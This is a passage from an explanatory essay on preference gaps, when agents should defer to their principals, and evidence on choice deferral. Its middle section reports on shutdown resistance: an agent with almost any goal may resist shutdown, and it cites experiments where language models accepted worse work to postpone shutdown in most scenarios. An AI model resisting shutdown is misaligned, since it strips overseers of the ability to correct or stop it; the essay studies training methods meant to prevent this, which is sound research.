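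A gap can even make deferring worse than acting. Suppose the default is (0, 0) and the new flat is equally likely to give the tenant (10, −1) or (−1, 10). The flat doesn't dominate the default in either case, so a tenant who is asked always keeps the default, and deferring yields (0, 0). Acting yields an average of (4.5, 4.5). If the agent averages payoffs, as the robot does in the game with one utility, acting dominates deferring here even though the tenant makes no mistakes and the agent is uncertain. The proposition's claim that deferring is never dominated holds if the agent instead compares results separately for each set of utilities the tenant might have.

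(Averaging also affects the claim that deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain and the human makes mistakes. If the tenant wrongly approves the switch from (1, 3) to (3, 1) half the time, deferring yields an average of (2, 2), which neither flat dominates. The claim survives on another criterion that Benavoli and colleagues consider, under which an option has to be best on at least one utility.)

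Part of the problem with (10, −1) is that dominance is as demanding here as it was for the tenant with a long list of flats. Most people would accept slightly higher rent for a much shorter commute.

### Adding a rule that gaps go to the human

Under Proposition 5, an agent may defer but does not have to, because deferring and acting can both be undominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that when the robot's actions are incomparable, it remains undecided and takes no action. But in practice the default then goes ahead, and the human may never learn that there was a decision to make. Benavoli and colleagues also expect robots to defer more often when people have several utilities, because these are harder to estimate. This effect, too, comes from uncertainty and would fade as the robot learned.

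A designer who wants the agent to refer preference gaps to the human therefore has to add a rule. One version adapts Gerasimou's maximally dominant choice so that the agent asks the principal whenever his rule would leave her with her outside option. Under this version, the tenant's agent would take A+ over A without asking her, but would ask her about A and B.

The rule needs a justification other than the payoffs, and one candidate is the tenant's authority. She hired the agent to carry out her preferences. Where she has none, the agent has no instructions to follow, and the flat and the money are hers. This explains why the agent should ask even if her answer would make her no better off. But it also allows her to waive the rule, for example by telling the agent to toss a coin whenever it finds a gap in her preferences, or to always choose the flat nearer her work.

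Legitimacy is a separate concern, and matters more when a decision affects other people. Wang suggests that some trade-offs between values should perhaps be reserved for humans even if AI agents become able to make them. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* asks whether there is an objective answer to who should get scarce health resources, the worst off or those who would benefit most. It concludes that whether people should delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake.

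In such cases it also matters which human the agent asks. An engineer who adjusts the weights in an organ-allocation system is a human in the loop, but patients have no particular reason to accept the engineer's view of how fairness compares with survival. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) is about AI systems in high-stakes social settings like this one. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the paper, mathematics alone cannot resolve vague questions about whether such systems are safe and ethical. Resolving them takes deliberation about the politics of a system's development and the context of its use, and developers should give those affected a way to respond.

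The remaining justification, from Chang's argument, is the human's power to commit. On Chang's view, the tenant's answer can itself make A the better flat for her. Of these justifications, only this one explains why asking could improve the result for a tenant who already knows everything about the flats. The assistance game excludes this possibility because it fixes the human's utilities before the robot defers.

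That benefit depends on what people do when asked. The tenant may drift by glancing at her agent's message and tapping the first flat on the list. Institutions can also fail to commit. Goodman suspects that research on algorithmic fairness has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to one definition without legislation.

A designer could also allow exceptions without rejecting Chang's account. Wang objects that an AI agent driving a car often can't wait for a human to answer. Chang denies only that parity itself makes a coin toss permissible, and she mentions saving time as a different kind of ground. If that ground is strong enough, the car may choose between two routes without asking a human, whereas a hiring committee can usually wait a few hours.

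## The view that the agent should pick or settle the matter itself

Wang argues that handing a hard choice to a human is often the wrong response. He uses cases like the planning software in a self-driving car, which repeatedly selects a path as the car moves, trading safety against comfort, progress and energy use. He calls any choice across a preference gap hard, while Chang uses the word only for choices between options on a par.

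Wang doubts that current AI agents can detect gaps, but he considers three ways an agent could respond once it has found one. The agent can defer to a human, as Chang recommends. It can pick an option, most likely at random. Or it can resolve the choice by revising its own objectives until it prefers one of the options.

### When asking is impractical

A driver cannot compare two paths and answer before the car has passed the point where they split. Even if she could react instantly, she would soon tire of the questions. If the software made ten choices a second and one in a thousand involved a gap, she would have to answer 36 questions an hour. Wang says that handing over every such choice would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious safety hazards, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems.

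He also points out that people have long let ordinary computer programs choose for them without requiring those programs to notice gaps. In his view, AI agents differ in that they are often more general and work under less supervision. He thinks designers should worry most about gaps where an agent chooses rarely and has time to spare, as an agent looking for a flat does.

An agent may have to choose too quickly or too often to ask someone each time, but its designer can ask in advance. In Wang's example of donated livers, an algorithm might rank patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once policy-makers have chosen the penalty, nobody needs to consult them when an organ arrives. Engineers do something similar when they set the weights for a car's planning software, although Wang notes that no one claims these weights express a defensible ethical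 judgement. The drawback of asking in advance is that people have to settle the trade-off without seeing the cases it will decide.

### Picking an option

Wang says randomisation is fast, uses few resources and may be fairer than the alternatives. Fairness matters mainly when the options favour different people. If two patients' claims to a liver are incomparable, a lottery gives each the same chance and prevents favouritism. A tenant choosing between two flats for herself gains nothing in fairness from a lottery.

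Whether picking is appropriate also depends on what is at stake. Wang imagines choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. He thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate in this case, even if the two are incomparable. But it seems unfitting for Sartre's student to toss a coin over whether to leave his mother, and Wang thinks the student is under pressure to deliberate until he has a preference.

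High stakes justify more deliberation, but they don't help a student who has finished deliberating, still has no preference, and has to do something. If he stays at home merely because he couldn't decide, it is hard to see why that is better than staying because of a coin flip.

An agent that picks repeatedly also needs to remember its past choices. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it could make the same losing swaps as the tenant who went from A+ to B and then to A. A designer can prevent this by barring the agent from choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

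### Why Wang thinks AI agents cannot resolve hard choices

Wang holds that an agent resolves a choice only if its preference comes from deliberation that changes the agent itself. A programmer can make an agent rank every pair of options by giving it one set of weights for its objectives, but Wang does not count this as resolving the choice. If Sartre's student deliberates and decides to fight, he has remade himself as someone who puts the struggle first, which he would not have done by following a coin toss.

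People can moderate their desires, reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities. According to Wang, no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way, so they cannot resolve a hard choice even if they recognise one. He calls this the Resolution Problem. He admits that he cannot prove no such technology exists and relies on expert opinion. Some systems modify the reward models that guide them, but only to a limited extent, and humans design the higher-level procedure they follow.

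The importance of that last difference is debatable. People also revise their aims using brains and upbringings they did not choose. Wang accepts that people's environment constrains them, but says they do not usually revise their aims to serve the purposes of a higher being. This difference in whose purposes the revision serves doesn't show that a system following a human-designed procedure could never form a preference of its own.

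Another difficulty is that an agent acting for someone else may form a preference that its principal doesn't share. The tenant in the earlier example finds both £5 and £12.50 a month reasonable for each minute saved on her commute. If her agent deliberates and settles on £10, it values the 40 minutes that flat A saves at £400, which is more than the extra £350 in rent, so it prefers A. The agent has not gone against the tenant's wishes, but she still has a preference gap, so from her point of view it has simply picked A.

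Its revised objectives could also lead it to choose badly later. Wang observes that an agent needs to adjust its objectives only within certain limits to resolve a hard choice, though he warns that acceptable and unacceptable adjustments may be hard to tell apart. If the tenant's agent settled on £15 a minute, it would pay up to £600 a month more for flat A, but she would consider anything above £500 too much at either rate.

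### Whether to build agents that can

Wang gives this risk of misalignment as one reason for caution. Another is that people already struggle to explain what AI systems do, and objectives that change would make their behaviour harder to track. A further possibility, raised in connection with Chang's proposal, is that some trade-offs should remain with humans.

However, some decisions may suit neither deferral nor picking. Wang also argues that randomising partly releases an agent from responsibility, because it breaks the causal connection between the agent's internal states and its actions. So if people want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents must resolve them. Wang calls this "a big 'if'", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable for anything.

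The accountability argument gives little support to building agents that resolve hard choices, as long as identifiable people decide when an agent may pick. Even if nobody can be held accountable for how a coin lands, somebody is accountable for the decision to use it. A hospital that allocates organs by lottery, for example, has to defend the lottery.

Wang thinks it is too early for an overall verdict. Agents that resolve choices seem most needed when a decision is too urgent to wait for a human and too serious to leave to a coin flip, such as how a car should divide risk between its passenger and a cyclist. But badly revised objectives could also do the most harm in these decisions. Humans can often settle such trade-offs in advance, which weakens the case for leaving them to the car.

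### When asking pays

An example with invented numbers shows when an agent should ask its principal and when it should toss a coin, judged only by results. Suppose the principal has a preference gap between two options, but might come to prefer one if she thought about them. The one she came to prefer would be worth 10 to her and the other 6. The agent can't predict which she would prefer, so a coin toss is worth 8 on average.

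Let c be the cost of asking, including her time and any delay, and let q be the chance that she forms a preference when the agent asks. If she forms one, she gets the option worth 10. If she doesn't, she tells the agent to toss a coin, which is worth 8. Asking is therefore worth

10q + 8(1 − q) − c = 8 + 2q − c.

This is more than 8 when c < 2q. If she has an even chance of forming a preference, the agent should ask whenever c is less than 1. If her chance is one in twenty, asking is worthwhile only when c is less than 0.1. At q = 0 she has the same lasting gap as before, so asking only loses c.

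(Options that the principal cannot rank do not really have values such as 10 and 6 for her. This doesn't affect the comparison, because if she forms no preference, asking and not asking both end in a coin toss.)

An agent that knows its principal well has less reason to ask. Suppose it can guess which option she would come to prefer and is right with probability p. When she would form a preference, its guess is worth 10p + 6(1 − p) on average, so asking is better only if c < 4q(1 − p). For an agent that is right nine times out of ten, the limit on c falls from 2q to 0.4q. Chang would reject this part of the calculation, because in her view a correct guess cannot replace the principal's own commitment.

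People who favour deferral can also reply that it may matter who decides, apart from which option the principal gets. One way to model this is to add a term v for the value to her of choosing for herself. Asking is then worthwhile when c < 2q + v, which can hold even if she will never form a preference. Presumably v is large for a career or a marriage, but it may be negative for the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona if she delegated the booking because she was tired of thinking about it.

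Defenders who appeal to the tenant's authority would not want to quantify this, because saving her five minutes does not entitle the agent to make a decision that is hers to make.

### Agents that leave their shutdown time to chance

In these examples the principal has the preference gap and the agent has to respond to it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving AI agents preference gaps of their own to prevent them from resisting when humans try to shut them down. An agent with almost any goal may have a reason to resist, since it can usually achieve more if it keeps running.

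Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. With such preferences, a paperclip-making agent could prefer making five paperclips to making four if it is shut down at noon either way. But it would have no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening.

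The agent's lack of preference between the evening and noon trajectories must be a gap rather than indifference, because adding a paperclip improves the evening trajectory but the agent still does not prefer it to the noon one. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them by chance. In his proposal, an agent shows that it has no preference by picking.

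It would be alarming if such an agent tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent would not do this, because it can never be certain when shutdown will come. Resisting only makes a late shutdown more likely, and uses up time or other resources. Thornley compares this to winning a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to make one more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference among shutdown times will not spend resources to change their probabilities. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

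In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it always allows shutdown.

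Thornley acknowledges exceptions. If the agent would see surviving after it resists shutdown as evidence of its own power, it may expect ten paperclips instead of two after a late shutdown. Resisting is then no longer worse for both shutdown times, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. He expects such cases to matter little, partly because the agent would put very few resources into resisting.

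Deferring to a human at each of these gaps would defeat the purpose of the training. The agent has a gap between every shorter trajectory and every longer one, so it would have to ask whenever it could choose its shutdown time. Asking would take time and computing power, and its only effect on the shutdown time would be to change how likely each time is. By the reasoning in the ice cream case, a neutral agent would not use resources for that. An agent that did would be spending resources to influence when it shuts down, which the training is meant to prevent. Humans also don't need the agent to ask, because they can shut it down whenever they like.

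This reasoning does not count against asking the tenant about flats A and B, because the preference gap is hers. An agent could be neutral about when it is shut down and still prefer, for any given shutdown time, to have consulted her before signing a lease.

In a version of Benavoli and colleagues' assistance game, a robot whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences can block its own shutdown, cause it or defer to the human. Thornley's proposal, by contrast, is meant to work even if training has given the agent the wrong goals.

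### Training agents to choose by chance

Researchers train such agents by placing them in the same situation many times and reducing the reward for a shutdown time each time the agent chooses it again. The agent gets the most reward by varying the shutdown time and doing its task as well as possible for whichever time it has chosen. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents this way to move around a grid, and the agents learned to do both.

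Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger agents and to language models. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven their language-model results, so they repeated those experiments with bigger models and randomised the order. The paper's October 2026 update gives results for four models. The researchers scored how randomly each model chose between two shutdown times, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. Models trained with the new reward scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training. Models trained with the new reward also still nearly always chose the better piece of work for a given shutdown time.

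In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the models would also refuse to accept a worse result in exchange for a later shutdown, which they had not been trained to do. In one prompt, a model had to summarise a legal case and could spend time on a script that made late shutdown more likely. The script lowered the quality of the summary for both shutdown times but raised its average score from 5.1 to 5.5. Across such prompts, conventionally trained models accepted worse results to postpone shutdown in 86% to 98% of their answers, and models trained with the new reward did so in 66% to 93%.

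The training therefore moved every model towards Neutrality, but all four still gave something up to postpone shutdown in most cases. When the gain from postponing was small, the newly trained models' rates of doing so fell to between 45% and 73%. The tests also used written scenarios, so no model faced an actual shutdown.

Leaving the shutdown time to chance can lower an agent's average score even when the training works. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers an agent that can press a button to extend its time on a grid and collect more coins. A conventional agent presses it, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it could collect by continuing. If it could collect one coin in the short run and 100 in the long run, it would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with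 the best performance for the same length of run. They acknowledge that expected score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

Thorstad also questions whether this drawback is necessary. An agent that cared about human preferences could treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm, and would then have a reason to comply.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments when they are uncertain about their shutdown time. Under a stronger condition that he derives, the agent adds up an option's value across the possible shutdown times and ignores their probabilities. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or invest for a return of $3 later. Taking the $1 is worth 1 whether shutdown is early or late, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 if shutdown is early and 3 if it is late, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

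But if it values a dollar the same whether shutdown comes early or late, it will also invest when early shutdown is 99% likely. The user then receives an average of three cents instead of a dollar. Designers can change how much weight the agent gives each shutdown time, but they would have to choose the weights without knowing how likely early shutdown will be in every situation the agent meets.

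## Does deferral show that the options are incomparable?

A tenant who takes neither flat A nor flat B may have a preference gap between them. Or she may dislike both flats, expect to regret her choice, struggle to compare the two, or think such an important decision deserves another week. An observer can infer a gap from her deferral only after ruling out these other causes. There is also some doubt about whether conflict between options makes people defer.

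### Replications of the conflict experiments

*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) revisits the published data and reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Simonson had co-written *Reason-based choice* with Shafir and Tversky thirty years earlier.

The replications covered three effects that earlier researchers had reported. People were supposed to defer more often:

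- from two conflicting options than from one option alone;
- from two conflicting options than from a pair in which one option dominates the other;
- when the trade-off between the options is hard than when it is easy, a finding that Mary Frances Luce published in 1998.

The results cast doubt on whether researchers can reproduce these effects. Evangelidis and colleagues do not rule out that conflict can cause deferral, but they conclude that finding a robust link will take more research.

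The replications averaged about 670 participants each. A study of that size with two equal groups would detect a 12-point rise in waiting, like the one for the compact-disc players, about nine times in ten. A study with about 120 students per group, like the original, would detect it only about half the time.

The doubt about dominated pairs matters most for the study of preference gaps, since a lone option was already an unreliable baseline. If many people had gaps between ordinary products and followed maximally dominant choice, they would defer more often when offered conflicting pairs than dominated ones, and the effect should be easy to reproduce. If it isn't, perhaps most participants could rank the options, or perhaps those who couldn't picked one anyway.

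Old experiments can also fail to replicate because their materials have dated. Chandrashekar and colleagues reported in 2021 that they could not reproduce Shafir's results for some of his problems about choosing and rejecting, which are of the same kind as the custody case. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that several features in those problems no longer struck people as good or bad as they once had. When they updated the features, they obtained the original results. The problem about a sale of compact-disc players may be dated too. This defence is weaker against Evangelidis and colleagues, though, because some of their replications were conceptual, meaning that they tested the same idea without copying the original study.

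Comparing groups can't show whether a particular person has a preference gap in any given choice. To show that, researchers need to see what the same person does when offered many different menus.

### Paying to defer

Costa-Gomes and colleagues collected records of this kind in their headphone experiments. They used five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. Some had a well-known brand, and one was wireless but came from a less familiar maker. Every participant saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose a headset from each menu, while the other could defer.

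At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headphones they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid the small fee described earlier, and winners who changed an earlier choice paid a larger fee of £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could try the headphones on before the final choice, while those in the second received no new information.

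About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and on average these people deferred at about 12 of the 26 menus.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues then measured how consistent people's choices were, leaving deferrals aside. They counted violations of WARP and also used two indices. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices one would have to discard for the rest to fit a single ranking of the headsets. The Swaps index uses the best-fitting ranking and counts, across all menus, the available headsets ranked above the one the participant chose. On both indices, 0 means perfect consistency.

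| Both experiments together | Forced to choose | Free to defer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never violated WARP | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Average Houtman–Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Average Swaps index | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.035 |

There is modest evidence that people who could defer chose more consistently. None of the differences in consistency is significant at the 5% level in either experiment alone. In a further experiment with 15 pairs of lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference in consistency between those who could defer and those who could not.

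They also tested which rule best fits each person's choices and deferrals combined. Maximally dominant choice with incomplete preferences fit better than utility maximisation for 81% of the people who deferred, or 29% of everyone who could defer. It fit perfectly for 30% of those who deferred. One participant chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y. Offered only v and z, this person deferred, much as Schelling did with his encyclopedias, and deferred again when w and y were added.

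However, the comparison is rather one-sided because it counts every deferral as an error for utility maximisation. If someone deferred 12 times, utility maximisation starts with 12 errors, so almost any rule that allows deferral would have an advantage over it. A fairer comparison would include rules that explain deferral by overload or regret. People deferred about as often from menus of five headsets as from menus of two, which is some evidence against overload. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

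The first experiment also included five menus with a single headset. Deferring at these menus made no sense for anyone hoping to win, because it could only cost them £1 and leave them with the same headset. Yet 58 of the 144 otherwise eligible participants who could defer did so at one or more of them. Difficulty comparing headsets can't explain these deferrals, because each menu offered only one. Some participants may have misunderstood the rules, and others may have wanted to try the headset on before agreeing to it.

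Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people from the main analysis, and including them made the results, if anything, stronger. Still, two in five people deferred, at a price, when the menu had only one headset and there was nothing to compare. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so it lacked this check.

### Whether people just skip their hardest choices

The people who could defer made fewer choices and presumably skipped the ones they found hardest. Their choices might have been more consistent just because people make fewer mistakes on easier choices.

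Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for part of this with a measure proposed by Reinhard Selten. They take the share of participants whose choices fit a single ranking and subtract the share of random choosers who would fit one by luck at the same menus. Someone who chooses at random from all 26 menus has about a one in 2.8 billion chance of fitting a ranking. The chance is much higher with only a few menus, and it averaged about 10% for the participants who could defer.

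After the correction, the score is 0.570 for those who had to choose and 0.609 for those who could defer. The difference has shrunk from 14 percentage points to about 4, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 128 and 154.

The correction also accounts only for which menus people skipped, not for how hard they found them, since a random chooser finds every menu equally hard. Suppose a participant has a complete ranking of the headsets but often mixes up two of them because they are so close. She will contradict herself now and then if she has to choose, but she will look perfectly consistent if she can defer and does so whenever those two are the best on offer. A participant who has a preference gap between the same two headsets, and picks at random when forced, could leave an identical record in both conditions.

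The improvement in consistency suggests that people often know which choices they would handle badly. It does not show whether they lacked a ranking of the options or had one that was hard to work out.

Participants also filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding". Among those who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third never violated WARP, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Among those who could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%. Being able to defer made the indecisive more consistent and made almost no difference to the decisive. This fits Luce and Raiffa's warning about forcing choices between incomparable options, but the questionnaire measures a general temperament, and an indecisive person can still prefer one headset to another. The people whose behaviour best fitted maximally dominant choice did not score significantly higher on the questionnaire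 than the rest.

Inexperience also explains some of the inconsistency. For people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. If we ignore everyone's first five decisions, the difference between the groups in the share of fully consistent people falls from 14 percentage points to 8.

### Deferring between lotteries

Headphones may be hard to compare because their features are so different, but lotteries over money are hard to compare mainly because of the arithmetic. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment, in which people faced the same 15 menus five times, happens to include two menus that help distinguish difficult arithmetic from a preference gap.

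On the first menu, lottery B1 gives a 30% chance of £10 and a 45% chance of £20, while B2 gives a 40% chance of £9 and a 35% chance of £24. The second menu offers the same two lotteries with every chance of winning halved, so C1 gives a 15% chance of £10 and a 22.5% chance of £20, while C2 gives a 20% chance of £9 and a 17.5% chance of £24.

If someone's preferences satisfy independence, halving the chances does not change how the lotteries compare, so they have a gap between B1 and B2 if and only if they have one between C1 and C2. If gaps were the only reason for deferring, people should have deferred equally often from both menus.

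With 308 participants and five rounds, each menu came up 1,540 times. People deferred 59 times from the first menu and 192 times from the second. Only two people deferred from the first menu in all five rounds, while 20 deferred from the second every time.

Some participants violated independence, and a few of them may have had a preference gap at one menu but not the other. But most of the extra deferrals probably have a simpler cause. The second menu has awkward probabilities and its lotteries are worth half as much, so participants had less reason to make the effort. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest both explanations.

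The share of participants who deferred at least once barely changed, from 16% in the first round to 15% in the last, and Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as possible support for Sen's assertive incompleteness. But the menu with by far the most persistent deferral also had the most awkward numbers, and seeing 22.5% and 17.5% five times doesn't necessarily make them easier to compare.

The menu of B1 and B2 is a better test for preference gaps, but people deferred there less than 4% of the time. They deferred about 1% of the time even when one lottery was clearly better, for example when it offered the same prizes with a smaller chance of winning nothing.

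### Deferring because time runs out

Most of the models so far describe which menus a person defers from, but not how long she thinks. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) uses sequential sampling models, in which a person considers one thing after another and builds up support for each option until one reaches a threshold. The paper adds a time limit, and the person defers if no option has reached the threshold by then.

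A simplified version with a single running score shows how this can imitate a preference gap. Suppose the tenant compares two flats by thinking of one consideration at a time. Each consideration favours the first flat with probability p, in which case she adds a point to the score. Otherwise it favours the second, and she subtracts a point. She takes the first flat if the score reaches +3 and the second if it reaches −3. If it has reached neither after nine considerations, she gives up for the day.

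The score is +1 or −1 after the first consideration. Each further pair of considerations leaves her undecided with probability 3p(1 − p), and there are four such pairs. The chance that she defers is therefore

(3p(1 − p))⁴.

This tenant has complete preferences. She is indifferent between A and B, prefers A+ slightly to B, and strongly prefers flat D, which is closer and cheaper than B.

| Flats | p | Takes the first | Takes the second | Defers |
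|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| A+ and B | 0.52 | 38% | 30% | 31% |
| D and B | 0.80 | 93% | 1% | 5% |

She defers about six times as often when the flats are evenly matched as when one is clearly better. Tversky and Shafir attributed this pattern to conflict, and Gerasimou's rule would explain it as a preference gap, but she defers only because she needs time to work out what she prefers.

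The second row is a bigger problem for researchers because the small improvement test also fails. Taking £20 off the rent of A hardly changes how often she defers. An observer who offered her A+ and B once and saw her defer might wrongly conclude that she was not indifferent between A and B. When she does choose, she takes A+ 56% of the time instead of 50%, but an observer would need to see more than 500 choices to detect this difference reliably.

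Giving her more time would help tell the two cases apart. If she could go through 21 considerations instead of nine, she would defer choosing between A and B only 6% of the time. If she had a lasting preference gap and followed Gerasimou's rule, she would defer however long she thought.

Bhatia and Mullett's full model reproduces eight published findings about deferral. In their experiment, people chose both with and without the option to defer, and the results confirmed the relationship the model predicts between decision times and deferral.

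The eight findings support the model less than they did in 2016, because two of the effects it reproduces may not exist. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson have since questioned the effect of a dominated option. The other effect comes from Dhar and Simonson, who reported that allowing people to choose nothing takes more customers from all-round average options than from extreme ones. In a forthcoming commentary, *A Reexamination of the Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications of their work, in which he found no systematic tendency for a no-choice option to draw people away from particular alternatives.

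There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the theory. If people defer because they run out of time, hurrying them should make them defer more. In five studies reported in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. They argue that people in a hurry switch to cruder rules, which don't weigh an option's good features against its bad ones.

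The sampling account can explain this if people also need less support to choose when they are in a hurry. Suppose the tenant has time for only four considerations but chooses as soon as the score reaches +2 or −2. She then defers 25% of the time when choosing between A and B, down from 32%, and 10% of the time when choosing between D and B, up from 5%. But a theorist who can adjust both the time limit and the threshold can explain many results after seeing them.

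Economists can get a similar pattern without modelling the thinking. In *The Decision-Conflict Logit* (2020), Gerasimou gives each option a fixed value and gives the outside option a value D(M) that depends on the menu and can stand for how hard the decision is. The chance of deferring is D(M) divided by the sum of D(M) and the values of the options. If flats A and B are worth 3 each, the tenant defers 25% of the time when D(M) is 2 and about 8% of the time when it is 0.5. She defers more often when the decision is harder, even though she has a value for every flat and therefore no preference gaps.

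### Importance and the number of options

A preference gap depends on the options and the person. If people defer more or less often when neither has changed, something else must be affecting whether they defer.

Higher stakes make people more likely to defer a choice. In the first experiment in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 200 people to imagine a letter from their employer about retirement plans. They could join the one popular plan it described, or look for more information and decide later. When the decision affected 80% of their retirement income, 87% put it off, compared with 69% when it affected 3%.

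People might reasonably defer an important decision so that they can search harder. To account for this, the second experiment made clear to participants that they could switch plans or leave at any time, so joining now would not stop them from searching. They still deferred more often when the decision was important (79%) than otherwise (65%). In later experiments in the series, importance affected deferral whether or not the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly dominant.

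Raising the stakes probably makes people defer more because they think an important decision should take longer. It would be odd if higher stakes created gaps between plans that people could otherwise rank. This explanation fits the sampling account, in which someone who demands more support before acting will defer more often unless one option is well ahead. Some participants may still have gaps, but this explanation means that the share of people who defer is a poor measure of how common gaps are.

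The number of options may also affect deferral, but the evidence that large menus discourage people is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *The “paradox of choice” is not robust* (2009) quotes an article which points out that shops do not seem to be cutting their ranges to sell more, and that Starbucks boasted of 87,000 drink combinations. The article also describes experiments that Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues designed to find out when choice discourages people.

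Dohmen and Gerasimou cite two meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies, for the suggestion that overload depends on whether the menu has a dominant option (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010; Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015). Dohmen and Gerasimou's own results weakly support this. People deferred 25 times from a menu of four lotteries with no clearly superior one, and 13 times from a menu of four in which one lottery was better than the others in nearly every respect. The difference is not quite significant at the 5% level.

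If overload disappears whenever one option is clearly best, the number of options matters less than how hard it is to find the best one. That counts against Gerasimou's overload model, in which adding a superior option never helps. It doesn't show whether people defer because of a preference gap or because comparison is slow, since a clearly superior option removes both problems.

### An experiment that would isolate a gap

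No single observation can distinguish a preference gap from every other cause of deferral, but a sequence of observations could come close. For the tenant's choice between flats, or a choice between headphones, the sequence would have four steps.

1. Offer each option on its own. Anyone who turns one down may find it not good enough, so only people who accept both continue.
2. Offer the two options together, with a small charge for deferring. To those who defer, offer the pair again with a small bonus added to one option, and then with the bonus added to the other.
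3. Raise the charge.
4. Come back later, give people plenty of time, and let them defer again.

The bonus has to be large enough to notice. The experimenter can check this by offering the same option with and without the bonus and seeing whether people take the one with it.

The causes of deferral discussed so far predict different results. The table assumes that a person with a gap follows maximally dominant choice.

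| Cause of deferral | Takes each option alone | Defers despite either bonus | Defers at a higher charge | Defers again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference gap | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gap that closes with thought | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An option is not good enough | no | – | – | – |
| Fear of regret | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Slow or difficult comparison | yes | usually | less often | less often |

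Existing experiments include parts of this sequence. The first headphone experiment had single options and a charge, but no bonuses. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's study, the bonus for committing at once was both a small improvement and the price of waiting. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that participants had to choose when they returned a week later, so the study did not test whether they would have deferred again. Dohmen and Gerasimou repeated every menu and let people defer each time, but did not offer single lotteries or add small bonuses to the hard pairs.

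Difficulty in comparing the options is the hardest cause of deferral to exclude, because people may be just as slow the second time. It would also help to vary the presentation, for example by showing the lotteries with rounder numbers or as coloured wheels. If someone stops deferring when the same options are easier to read, she probably had a preference all along.

Raising the charge has a drawback too. Under Gerasimou's rule, an agent with a preference gap defers however much it costs her, but few people would do that. Someone who can't rank two headsets and faces a £20 charge for deferring will probably choose one. A researcher applying the third step would then wrongly conclude that she was only afraid of regret. It would be better to raise the charge gradually and record the amount at which each person stops deferring.

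The sequence also misses people who respond to a gap by picking an option straight away. Cettolin and Riedl, whose work Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarise, tried to find these people by offering a random device. Participants could choose a lottery with known chances, choose a bet with unknown ones, or let the device decide. Half used the device more than once. In a follow-up experiment, about half of those who used it repeatedly would never pay even a small amount for it, as one would expect of people with a preference gap and no particular liking for chance. About a third would always pay, so they seem to have wanted the randomness itself.

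## Is it rational to defer when every option is better than none?

Suppose the experimenter has ruled out every other explanation, and the tenant has a lasting preference gap between flats A and B. She would take either one if it were the only flat available, but she takes neither when offered both. By Friday, other people have rented them, and she is still on her friend's sofa, which she considers worse than either flat.

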